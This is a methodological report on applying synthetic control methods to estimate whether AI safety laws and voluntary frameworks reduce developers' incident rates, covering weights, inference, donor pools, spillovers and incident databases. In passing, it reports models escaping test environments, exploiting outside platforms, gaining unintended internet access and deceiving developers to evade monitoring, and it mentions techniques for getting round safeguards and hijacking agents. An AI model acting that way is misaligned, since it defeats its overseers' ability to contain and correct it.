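# Estimating the effect of AI safety rules with synthetic controls: weights, inference and valid confidence intervals

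## What a synthetic control is and what it would estimate for an AI safety rule

The synthetic control method is a statistical technique for estimating the effect of a law, programme or event on a single place or organisation (the "unit"). A researcher takes similar units that were not affected, finds the weighted average of them that most closely tracked the affected unit beforehand, and follows that average afterwards. The average serves as an estimate of what would have happened to the affected unit without the event, and the gap between the two is the estimated effect. Economists devised the method in the early 2000s to study regions and countries, and government agencies, think tanks, medical researchers and consulting firms have since adopted it.

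AI safety rules pose the same kind of problem. Suppose an AI developer adopts a new safety practice, or becomes subject to a law that doesn't cover its competitors, and reports of harmful incidents involving its products then fall. The rule may have caused the fall, or reports may have fallen for every developer that year because users changed their habits or journalists lost interest. A synthetic control made from developers without the rule would estimate how much of the fall would have happened anyway. It is harder to put a trustworthy margin of error on that estimate, because the data may contain only one developer with the rule.

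### Terrorism in the Basque Country, tobacco in California

Abadie and Gardeazabal (2003) introduced the method in *The Economic Costs of Conflict* to estimate how much the violence of the separatist group ETA had cost the Basque Country. A before-and-after comparison would mislead, because all of Spain was in a slump when the violence peaked. Comparing the region with the rest of Spain would also mislead, because their economies already differed before large-scale terrorism began. In the 1960s, Basque output per head averaged 5,285 dollars (at 1986 prices) against 3,633 for Spain as a whole, and industry made up 45% of Basque output against 27% nationally.

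So they built a comparison region as a weighted average of the 16 others. The weights were 0.85 on Catalonia, 0.15 on Madrid and zero on the rest, which gave a "synthetic" Basque Country with output per head of 5,271 dollars in the 1960s. Output per head in the real and synthetic regions moved together until 1975, after which the real region fell behind by roughly 10% over the 1980s and 1990s.

*Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) turned this idea into a general method and applied it to California's Proposition 99. Voters passed the measure in November 1988, which raised the state's cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. The paper used annual cigarette sales per head for each state from 1970 to 2000. It excluded the District of Columbia and the states that had run large tobacco-control programmes of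 their own or raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more. The remaining 38 states formed the donor pool, the set of untreated units that may receive weight. Only five received any: Utah (0.334), Nevada (0.234), Montana (0.199), Colorado (0.164) and Connecticut (0.069).

The synthetic California closely matched the real one before the law. In 1988, sales were 90.1 packs per person in California and 91.6 in the synthetic version, while the 38 donor states averaged 114.2. Actual sales fell below the synthetic figure from 1989. By 2000 the gap was about 26 packs per person, and over the whole period from 1989 it averaged almost 20 packs, or about 25%. The researchers repeated the analysis for each of the 38 donor states as if it had passed the law instead, and none had as large a gap after the law relative to its gap before.

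An earlier regression study compared California with the rest of the country and estimated the effect in 1997 at about 14 packs. The synthetic control estimate was 24. Abadie and colleagues attribute part of the difference to states such as Massachusetts and Florida, which passed similar laws in the 1990s but stayed in the older study's comparison group. When comparison units adopt the same policy, its estimated effect is too small, which matters a good deal in an industry where companies copy one another's safety practices.

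### The weights and the effect in symbols

For an AI safety rule, the units are developers. The treated developer is numbered 1, and the J developers in the donor pool are numbered 2 to J + 1. There are T₀ periods, say months, before the rule takes effect and T₁ after. $Y_{jt}$ is the incident rate of developer j in period t, for instance incidents per million hours of use. The outcome has to be a rate because the weights sum to one, and no weighted average of small developers' raw counts could match the count of a very large one.

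After the rule starts, the treated developer has two possible outcomes in each period: $Y^{I}_{1t}$, its incident rate with the rule, and $Y^{N}_{1t}$, its rate without. Only the one with the rule ever becomes visible. The average effect on the treated is the mean difference between them,

$$\tau = \frac{1}{T_1}\sum_{t=T_0+1}^{T_0+T_1} E\left[Y^{I}_{1t} - Y^{N}_{1t}\right],$$

where E denotes an expected value. A negative τ means that the rule reduced incidents. Estimating it comes down to filling in the missing $Y^{N}_{1t}$.

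The weights w do this job. In the form that Koo and Guo (2026), in *Synthetic Control with Weight Uncertainty*, use, they solve a constrained least-squares problem on the pre-treatment data:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{t=1}^{T_0}\Big(Y_{1t} - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j Y_{jt}\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_j \ge 0,\ \ \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j = 1.$$

In words, choose the mix of donors whose incident rate came closest to the treated developer's before the rule, counting large misses more heavily than small ones. The estimate of the effect is then the average gap afterwards:

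$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{T_1}\sum_{t=T_0+1}^{T_0+T_1}\Big(Y_{1t} - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1}\hat{w}_j Y_{jt}\Big).$$

In an invented example, donor A records 2 incidents per million hours every month before the rule, donor B records 6, and the treated developer records 3. Weights of 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B reproduce the 3 exactly. After the rule, the donors rise to 3 and 8, so the synthetic control rises to 4.25, while the treated developer rises to only 3.5. The estimated effect is therefore a reduction of 0.75 incidents per million hours. A before-and-after comparison would instead give an estimated increase of 0.5.

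The simplex constraint requires the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one, which keeps the synthetic control within the range of the donors' observed data. Ordinary regression can go outside that range because it allows negative weights. In the German reunification example in *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021), regression gave negative weights to Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain when constructing a comparison for West Germany. The simplex constraint also tends to give most donors a weight of exactly zero, so readers can see which few developers make up the comparison and object to specific ones. Several sets of weights may still fit equally well, particularly when the donors move closely together.

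Both original studies matched on more than past outcomes. For California, the researchers also used cigarette prices, income, the share of young people and beer consumption, and gave each variable its own importance in the fit. Abadie warns against dropping such predictors merely for convenience, because any predictor left out must then be matched indirectly through past outcomes.

### Why a good match in the past might last

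Nothing so far explains why a mix that tracked the treated developer before the rule should go on tracking it. The usual justification is a factor model, in which a few shared forces drive every developer's outcomes and each developer has its own sensitivity to them. Abadie and colleagues write the outcome without treatment as

$$Y^{N}_{jt} = \delta_t + \theta_t Z_j + \lambda_t \mu_j + \varepsilon_{jt}.$$

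Here $\delta_t$ is a shift that affects all developers equally. $Z_j$ holds observable characteristics of developer j, such as the share of its usage that comes from coding tools, and $\theta_t$ is the effect of those characteristics in period t. $\lambda_t$ represents shared forces that nobody measures directly, such as a newly discovered trick for getting round models' safeguards, and $\mu_j$ is developer j's sensitivity to those forces. Finally, $\varepsilon_{jt}$ is a temporary shock specific to developer j that averages zero.

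Subtract the synthetic control from the treated developer, supposing that the rule does nothing, and what remains is

$$\theta_t\Big(Z_1 - \sum_j w_j Z_j\Big) + \lambda_t\Big(\mu_1 - \sum_j w_j \mu_j\Big) + \sum_j w_j\left(\varepsilon_{1t} - \varepsilon_{jt}\right).$$

The common movement $\delta_t$ cancels because the weights sum to one. The term in Z vanishes if the mix matches the treated developer's observed characteristics, and the passing shocks after treatment have a mean of zero. The term in μ is a problem if the mix's sensitivities differ from the developer's, because the next shared shock then opens a gap that looks exactly like an effect of the rule.

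Nobody can match μ directly, but a mix with the wrong sensitivities would have diverged from the treated developer whenever the shared forces moved, unless passing shocks happened to cancel the difference each time. That is very unlikely over a long record with small shocks. Abadie and colleagues use this reasoning to bound the bias when the mix reproduces the pre-treatment record exactly. The bound shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of T₀. It grows with the size of the passing shocks and the number of shared forces. It also grows with J, because a larger donor pool offers more ways to fit noise. Abadie stresses that a long record does not make up for a poor fit, since the argument assumes a close one.

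The factor model makes a weaker assumption than the older difference-in-differences method, which subtracts the comparison group's change from the treated unit's change and assumes that the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. Difference-in-differences corresponds to the special case in which $\lambda_t$ is constant over time. The parallel movement assumption fails when shared shocks affect some developers more than others, and such shocks are easy to imagine in AI.

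California had 19 years of data before the law, and over that period synthetic California's cigarette sales were typically within two packs per person of the actual figure of around a hundred. AI developers have no comparable record. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so even a perfect monthly record of consumer chatbot incidents would cover only about four dozen months, before and after the rule combined. Monthly incident counts are also likely to be small and erratic, and the bound gives the least protection when the record is short and noisy.

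### What has to be true of the developers

For $\hat{\tau}$ to measure the effect of a safety rule, some mix of donors must be able to match the treated developer. In the tobacco data, New Hampshire had the highest sales per head in every year before Proposition 99, so no average of other states could come close to it. The same problem would arise for an AI developer that adopts a practice because its safety record is the worst in the industry, or adopts it first because it is already the most careful. Both cases seem quite likely. As a partial solution, Abadie discusses matching changes in the outcome, or deviations from each unit's own average, instead of levels. Taking changes can increase the noise.

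The relationship between the treated developer and the donors must also stay stable. Koo and Guo require the correct weights to be the same before and after treatment, and they call a violation a weight shift. If the treated developer moves from chatbots into autonomous agents three months after adopting the rule, and the donors do not, the old weights describe the developer only as it was before the move.

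A developer may also change its products in anticipation of a law, while the law is still going through drafts and consultations. Part of the effect then falls in the pre-treatment period and distorts the fit. The standard remedy is to date the treatment from the earliest moment the developer could have reacted. This leaves less pre-treatment data but does not in itself bias the result, because the method allows the effect to differ between periods, including periods with no effect.

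Finally, the rule must not affect the donors. In California, the concern was that anti-smoking sentiment might spread to other states, or that tobacco companies might shift advertising money out of those states. Either would have made the estimated effect too small. For AI, the bias could go in either direction. If the treated developer publishes its new safeguard and competitors copy it, the donors improve and the estimate shrinks. If the safeguard drives malicious users to competitors, the donors get worse and the rule looks better than it is, because some of the harm has only moved to them. It would be hard to tell from the gap alone which had happened.

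Even if all these conditions hold, the effect can be too small to detect. With one treated developer, a reduction about the size of its ordinary month-to-month variation looks like part of that variation.

### What a confidence interval means with one treated developer

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure whose ranges should contain the true τ 95% of the time if the data were generated over and over. The percentage that actually contain τ is the procedure's coverage. If only 80% do, the procedure undercovers, and people who rely on it will be too sure of their conclusions.

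Repeating a drug trial would mean drawing another sample of patients. It is less clear what repeating a synthetic control study would mean. Abadie points out that the Basque study used every region of Spain, so there was no larger population to sample from again. The same would be true of a study of all the leading AI developers. One can imagine the same developers over the same years with different temporary shocks, or one can imagine assigning the treatment to a different developer. These two kinds of repetition lead to different methods of inference.

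The standard errors that researchers usually report are little help because they leave out the larger source of uncertainty, which is whether the mix of donors matches the incident rate a treated developer would have had without the rule. Abadie and colleagues explain that in comparative studies these errors measure how precisely a sample, such as a survey of workers, estimates an aggregate, such as a city's employment rate. With complete data they would be zero. A regulator with a perfect log of every incident at every developer would therefore have no sampling error, but would be no more certain that the mix of donors was right.

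The problem is worse with only one treated developer, because shocks specific to that developer can't average out across others. If a leak or a badly tested release raises its incident rate for the rest of the study, we can't separate the effect of that event from the effect of the rule. Averaging over many post-treatment months helps with short-lived shocks, which is one reason Koo and Guo target the time-averaged effect. An estimate of the effect in a single month uses only one post-treatment observation of the treated developer, and inference about that effect requires extra assumptions.

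However, averaging over months does not reduce errors in the weights, because the same $\hat{w}$ is used in every month after the rule. If it gives too much weight to a donor with a high incident rate, the synthetic control is too high in all of those months. The weights are a nuisance parameter, a quantity the researcher has to estimate in order to estimate the one of interest. In simulations by Koo and Guo, conventional confidence intervals contained the true effect less often than their stated confidence level in settings where the estimate does not follow the bell curve on which those intervals are based.

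### What anyone has measured so far

No one appears to have published a synthetic-control estimate of how an AI safety rule affected developers' incident rates. The wider literature on AI governance contains little evidence on outcomes of any kind. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), a study of 480 incidents from the public AI Incident Database, says it is still unclear whether accountability mechanisms work when deployed systems cause harm. The study examines the prior question of whether the obligations take effect in practice at all.

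Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describe the analysis of AI incidents as nascent and find no standard requirements for monitoring or reporting them. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred, while California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, so incident rates recorded under the two laws would not be comparable without further work.

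Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to estimating an effect in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They compared media-reported self-driving car incidents in the six months before and after each of 17 events. Eight were regulatory actions, and the rest were fatal crashes, company decisions and product launches. None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. They consider this null result informative, which seems generous because the series contains only 75 incidents over 128 months. With three or four incidents in a typical six-month window, a rule's effect would have had to be enormous to be detected.

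Similar tests covered 22 governance events aimed at deepfakes, using three-month windows and a measure of incidents adjusted for media attention and the availability of deepfake software. A TikTok policy change in August 2020 coincided with a significant fall in this measure, and Facebook's contest to build better deepfake detectors coincided with a significant rise of almost the same size. The measure did not change significantly when the EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

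None of these tests has a comparison group, so they cannot separate the effect of a measure from a trend that was already under way. When Abraham and colleagues grouped the deepfake measures into waves, risk increased significantly after the two earliest waves, which they attributed to an existing upward trend. A synthetic control could remove that trend if there were donors on the same trend, but deepfake tools circulate as free software among anonymous users, so there is no obvious set of developers to compare.

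Self-driving cars are more promising. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, so a record exists for each company. When Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its reported collisions dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none. The media-based series showed no such drop, because coverage of the suspension pushed it up. The drop in the mandatory count is unmistakable, but it happened because Cruise's cars had stopped driving, so it is not evidence of how safely they drove.

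## Choosing the treated developers, the adoption date and the comparison developers

Deepfake software had no obvious set of developers to compare. The companies that train the largest general-purpose models are easy to list, but nearly all of them came under the same rules at nearly the same time. To build a synthetic control from them, researchers have to decide for each candidate rule which developers count as treated, from what date, and which developers remain for comparison.

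### Three state laws that cover the same companies

California's SB 53 was the template for the other state laws on frontier AI, the models that take the most computing power to train. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Any developer of such a model must publish a short transparency report with each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic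 risks.

The law therefore has two grades of treatment. A frontier developer with less revenue has some of the duties but not the central one, so it can't serve as an untreated donor, except perhaps in a study of the framework duty alone. If its revenue passes 500 million dollars in 2026, it becomes a large developer in 2027. The thresholds may also change, because California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) treats which companies to cover as one of the choices California faces in implementing the law.

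New York's RAISE Act closely follows the California law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its revenue threshold is the same as California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, the act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, so a foreign developer with customers there isn't automatically exempt.

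Illinois's law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but only its disclosure and whistleblower duties begin then. The framework and audit duties for large developers begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It is the first US law to require these developers to have an annual audit by an independent third party, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

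John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three laws in the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and describes a common core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This similarity makes it harder to estimate each law's effect separately, because a company covered by one will usually be covered by all three.

### Europe's AI Act, voluntary frameworks and the White House accord

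The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers on August 2, 2026, as The Next Web reported that month. A researcher could defend either date as the start of treatment. Models are presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, starting at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. So some developers that SB 53 leaves untreated already have European duties, provided they offer their models in the EU.

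Companies started writing safety frameworks well before any law required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and Meta its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. When California's legislators later passed SB 53, they wrote in its preamble that the major developers had already made such frameworks a voluntary best practice, but that not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail.

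A study of SB 53 would therefore compare a framework that a company can abandon with one that the state can enforce, which is a much narrower contrast than having a framework or not having one. Bailey defends mandated transparency partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. If a developer was already keeping its commitments, the law might change its incident rate very little, and a null result would not be evidence about whether frameworks work.

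Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that the White House accord of September 29, 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists the six companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Signing the accord does not by itself change a model, so the treatment arguably starts when the auditors begin work.

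### Who is left for the donor pool

| Rule or practice | Possible start of treatment | Developers that remain untreated |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Those that train only below 10²⁶ operations |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | The same, and those with no presence in New York |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | Smaller developers; for audits, everyone until 2028 |
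| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2026 for fines | Those that stay out of the EU market |
| Voluntary frameworks | From September 2023, company by company | Late adopters, until they publish |
| White House accord | September 29 or December 31, 2026 | Everyone except the six signatories |

The accord seems to leave the most donors. These include Microsoft and Amazon, the only large American developers on the list that are not among the six signatories. But Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, and Amazon sells access to Anthropic's, so incidents at these two donors partly involve the signatories' models.

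The remaining developers are small companies, foreign companies and those that release open weights, which anyone can download and run. The small companies are untreated because SB 53, according to its preamble, should avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. Open-weight developers have a different problem as donors. They can't count the hours that other people run their models, so their incident rates have no reliable denominator. A Chinese developer that serves mainly Chinese users faces different laws, news coverage and kinds of misuse.

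These developers may also be too different for any weighted average to match a frontier developer, as the other states were for New Hampshire in the tobacco data. Adding a constant to the synthetic control corrects a steady gap in level, but not differences in how developers respond to shared shocks. A new way of hijacking agents that browse the web might double the frontier developer's incident rate without affecting a donor that sells only a chatbot.

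The donor pool will probably shrink further. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists other bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. In November 2026, California's government recommended mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, not only frontier developers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If a rule exempted no developers within its reach, none of them could serve as donors.

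### Anticipation and the adoption date

A statute has several dates, and a developer can respond to any of them. Morrison Foerster notes that New York delayed enforcement of the RAISE Act to January 2027 to give developers more time to assess their duties and comply. A developer that uses the time as intended will have new procedures in place by, say, autumn 2026, so a study should date the treatment from before then.

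The earlier the researcher sets the adoption date, the less pre-treatment data remains. An ideal monthly record of ChatGPT incidents starting in December 2022 would have 37 months before SB 53 took effect, 34 before the end of September 2025, when the governor signed it, and 25 before January 2025, when a legislator introduced it. Using the introduction date best guards against anticipation effects, but few companies would overhaul their procedures for a bill that might fail. The signature date looks like the better compromise for SB 53, though a developer that helped negotiate the bill may have known what was coming.

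The same choice exists for voluntary practices, where it is harder to see. A company usually tries out a safety framework internally before publishing it, and outsiders may never learn when the trial began. Publication could therefore mark the end of the change in practice rather than its start.

### Several rules in the same month

If incident rates fall at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in spring 2027, it will be hard to attribute the fall to any one measure, because at least three will have started for these companies within about a month of one another. The accord's signatories are due to have outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The New York act and the first Illinois duties take effect the next day, and the accord's minimum standards are due by January 31.

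No weighting of donors can separate the effect of the audits from that of the frameworks, so the estimate is the effect of the whole bundle. That may still be worth knowing, but a legislator in Michigan couldn't use it to decide which of the two to copy.

A single law can also combine several measures. SB 53 covers frameworks, transparency reports, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, and the reporting duty could raise the number of recorded incidents even if the other measures reduce the actual number. Effects are easier to separate in Illinois, because its audit duty starts a year after its disclosure duty. But a researcher has to wait until 2028, and would then need donors that had not become subject to any other new rule in the meantime.

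### Spillover to the donors

The bias from copied safeguards or displaced users depends on the weights of the donors they reach, as Cao and Dowd (2019) show in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*. Let $\alpha_j$ be the effect of the rule on donor j in some month. Then the bias, with a long pre-treatment record, is

$$-\sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j\,\alpha_j.$$

Suppose a donor has a weight of 0.4. If it copies a safeguard that lowers its rate by 1 incident per million hours, the estimated reduction will be too small by 0.4 incidents per million hours. If an influx of abusive users instead raises its rate by 1, the estimate will be too large by the same amount.

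Synthetic control can make the spillover problem worse. Cao and Dowd warn that if spillovers travel through the same channels as the shared forces in the factor model, the fit will give more weight to the donors that the rule contaminates. This seems likely in AI, because the developers that most resemble OpenAI are the ones that hire its former staff, read its safety reports and attract its dissatisfied customers.

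A less obvious spillover runs through the supply chain. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari model a company that builds a general-purpose model and "domain specialists" that adapt it for uses such as medical screening. The upstream company first chooses how much to invest in safety. Each specialist then invests more, and the two share the revenue. The paper shows that a weak minimum standard that applies only to specialists can make the final product less safe, because the upstream company can cut its own safety spending and rely on the specialist to make up the difference.

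A numerical example of their simplest version can show what a synthetic control would estimate. Suppose two identical specialists use one upstream model, and every unit of safety in a finished product earns 4, split equally between the upstream company and the specialist. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, the upstream company earns 4 for each unit of safety it adds, 2 from each product, so it adds safety until one more unit would cost 4, which happens at 2 units. Each specialist earns 2 per unit and adds 1, so both products end with a safety level of 3.

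Now a regulator requires a level of 2.8 from the first specialist only. The upstream company knows that this product will reach 2.8 anyway, so its own spending pays off only through the second product. It cuts its contribution from 2 to 1, and its profit rises from 8 to 8.6. The first specialist makes up only enough of the shortfall to reach 2.8. The second still adds 1, so its product drops from 3 to 2.

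The rule has lowered safety in the regulated product by 0.2. A researcher who used the second specialist as the donor would estimate that the rule had raised it by 0.8, since the two products were equally safe before the rule and now stand at 2.8 and 2. The estimate has the wrong sign, and the researcher could not detect the error from the pre-treatment fit. These numbers hold the revenue split fixed, whereas Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain over it, and the effect depends on the standard being weak.

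### Rules adopted because of incidents

OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported. From September 20 to October 1 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the second pause and lasting changes, such as running frontier training without live internet access.

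It is hard to tell whether those changes reduced incidents. The September pause began because something had just gone wrong, so the months before it are likely to look worse than usual. For example, a developer that averages 4 incidents a month and adopts a safeguard straight after a month with 9 will probably return to about 4 even if the safeguard is useless. This is called regression to the mean. The donors had no such bad month, so subtracting their incidents doesn't remove the fall, which looks like an effect of the safeguard.

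The error can also make an effective safeguard look like a failure. If the 9 incidents were the first sign of a lasting problem, for example because newer models are better at escaping test environments, the rate would have kept climbing without a safeguard. One that held it at 9 would have worked, even though the rate didn't fall.

Governments respond to incidents too. According to the Governor of California, the state's November recommendations came after dozens of cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. Fixed legal start dates partly avoid this problem. Worries about AI may explain why California passed SB 53, but no developer's spike in incidents determined its start date of January 1, 2026. For voluntary measures, a researcher can leave out the months around the incident that prompted the measure, though this shortens an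 already short record. The researcher can also look for donors that had a similar spike and did nothing, but there may be none, because a serious incident at one company tends to alarm the others.

### Other units and later adopters

One way to get more donors is to compare models instead of developers. SB 53's framework duty applies to a large developer's frontier models, so the developer's smaller models, which have the same management and some of the same customers, could serve as a comparison. However, the same safety staff probably work on both, and improvements to one will reach the other. Users with dangerous requests may also move to whichever model refuses less.

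Deployers, the companies that build products on other firms' models, are far more numerous. But hundreds of deployers that share one base model also share its failures, so they provide much less independent information than hundreds of unrelated companies would. A rule on one deployer can also affect others, as in the supply-chain example, where it harmed an untreated neighbour.

Synthetic controls have worked well for comparing jurisdictions, for instance in studies of cigarette taxes. A researcher studying AI might compare incidents per user in states with and without a frontier law, but developers rarely build a separate model for each state. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the California, New York and Illinois laws a de facto national standard, and George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard. If they do,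 a California rule that lowers incidents there would also lower them in Texas, and the comparison would show no effect.

Staggered adoption, in which units start treatment at different dates, looks more promising. A developer that adopts a practice later is untreated until then, and it often resembles the early adopter more than a developer that never adopts does. Developers adopted the voluntary frameworks at different dates. After Anthropic adopted its policy in September 2023, OpenAI could serve as a donor for about three months, Google DeepMind for about eight and Meta for about seventeen.

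The record is weakest at its start, because Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, which leaves only six months before adoption for fitting the weights. Late adopters may also have begun changing their practices before they published anything. A safeguard that takes a year to work will show no effect in a three-month comparison. Treating Meta as the first adopter's only long-running donor would make the whole estimate depend on whatever happened to Meta.

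### Adjusting for spillover

Researchers often drop contaminated donors. This works if enough similar donors remain, which is doubtful when the most similar ones are also the most exposed. Cao and Dowd keep the contaminated donors and estimate the spillovers along with the direct effect.

They begin by fitting a synthetic control to every developer, donors included, as a weighted average of all the others plus a constant. Put the weights in a matrix W, with one row per developer, and the constants in a vector a. Before the rule, the outcomes then satisfy $Y_t = a + WY_t + u_t$, where $u_t$ is the error of each fit. Afterwards the same relationship should hold for the outcomes without the rule, which are the observed outcomes minus the effects α:

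$$(I-W)(Y_t-\alpha)-a = u_t.$$

There are as many unknown effects as developers, so the researcher must restrict them. In Cao and Dowd's main version, she lists the donors the rule might have affected and sets the effect on all other donors to zero. She then estimates the remaining effects by least squares, which makes the errors on the right as small as possible.

In an invented case with three developers, each one's incident rate tracked the simple average of the other two before the rule. Without the rule, all three would have had 4 incidents per million hours. After the rule, the treated developer has 2, a donor that copied its safeguard has 3, and an isolated donor has 4. The ordinary synthetic control is the average of the two donors, 3.5, so the estimated effect is −1.5. Cao and Dowd's method solves for untreated rates for the first two developers that make each of the three rates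 equal the average of the other two. The only solution is 4 for both, which gives a direct effect of −2 and a spillover of −1.

This version needs at least one unaffected donor. If the rule might have affected all three developers, adding the same amount to every untreated value would still leave each equal to the average of the others, so the data could not rule out such a shift. Cao and Dowd's method can sometimes work without an unaffected donor, but it then requires more assumptions about the spillovers, such as how fast they fade with distance from the treated unit.

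Their simulations suggest that the adjustment is worth making when the unaffected donors differ greatly from the treated unit. They used one treated unit, 13 exposed donors, 37 unaffected donors and 50 periods before treatment, with a true effect of 5. When the unaffected donors closely resembled the treated unit, the typical error was 1.10 after dropping the exposed donors and 1.18 with the adjustment. When the unaffected donors were very different, dropping the exposed donors gave an error of 3.81, compared with 1.48 for the adjustment. AI seems closer to the second case, because the donors that a rule doesn't affect tend to be small or foreign. But no one has 37 unaffected AI developers, or 50 months of clean incident data from before a rule.

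Cao and Dowd also reexamine California's cigarette tax. Nevada had received much of the weight in synthetic California, but Californians could drive there for cheaper cigarettes, which would raise Nevada's sales and exaggerate the tax's estimated effect. They estimate a spillover of about 27 packs per person in Nevada two years after the tax. Once they allow for spillovers, the effect on California in the first two years is no longer statistically significant.

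For cigarettes, a map helped identify which donors the treatment might have affected, but there is no equivalent for AI. Cao and Dowd advise listing every donor suspected of being affected. Their test can reject a wrong list, but passing it doesn't prove the list is right. There are only a handful of AI developers, and they read one another's papers and compete for the same users, so a cautious researcher might suspect all of them.

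## Building an incident-rate series that means the same before and after

Comparing a handful of developers requires a monthly incident rate for each one, which nobody publishes. A researcher would have to build the series from news databases, company disclosures and whatever regulators release. A safety rule can change how many incidents these sources record as well as how many happen, so a change in the series may have little to do with safety.

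### What the public databases count

Human editors run the AI Incident Database, which collects cases where AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Its annual count stayed under 100 until 2022, then reached 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's monitor, which gathers incidents automatically from news in many languages, recorded 435 for January 2026 alone. Stanford HAI relies mainly on the AI Incident Database because its records are more stable, though they lean towards English-language media and high-profile cases.

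Some entries in the OECD monitor are duplicates. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025. After removing duplicates and articles about the problem in general, they were left with three individual cases.

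The count in the smaller database depends on what its editors have had time to research. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton, one of the editors, describes the 148 entries added between May and July 2026. After seeing reports of fake election videos in Kosovo, he searched back through the local press, which added a cluster of Kosovan incidents to the database. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

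The same batch includes at least seven entries about harms involving ChatGPT or its model GPT-4o between February and July 2025. OpenAI's record for those months was still growing a year later, and a study that used the database in April 2026 would have missed all seven. If the editors have gone back over the treated developer's old incidents but not the donors', their counts aren't comparable. A researcher could count only incidents added to the database within, say, six months of happening, which treats every month alike but discards the late entries.

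### Whose incident it was

A synthetic control requires each incident to be linked to a named developer. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the AI Incident Database's records, lists no known developer for almost half of them. Among incidents linked to the ten most frequently reported developers, OpenAI accounts for 14% and Meta for 10%. If OpenAI also accounted for 14% of the 362 incidents in 2025, it had about four a month. Its true share that year may well be higher, since its count jumped after ChatGPT's release, but most other developers would have fewer incidents than OpenAI.

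Incidents are similarly concentrated in a larger collection. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three databases into 9,001 incidents since 2016 and studied 1,901 that involved companies with US securities filings. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of those 1,901. The small developers in the donor pool will have no recorded incidents in most months.

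Even when an incident record names a developer, it may name the wrong one. If a start-up builds a customer-service agent on OpenAI's model and the agent leaks data, the incident could belong to either company. Allmendinger and colleagues assign it to the company that provided or deployed the finished system, not to the supplier of the underlying model. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that finding the real cause requires activity logs and the model's written reasoning, which public databases usually lack because reporting to them is voluntary.

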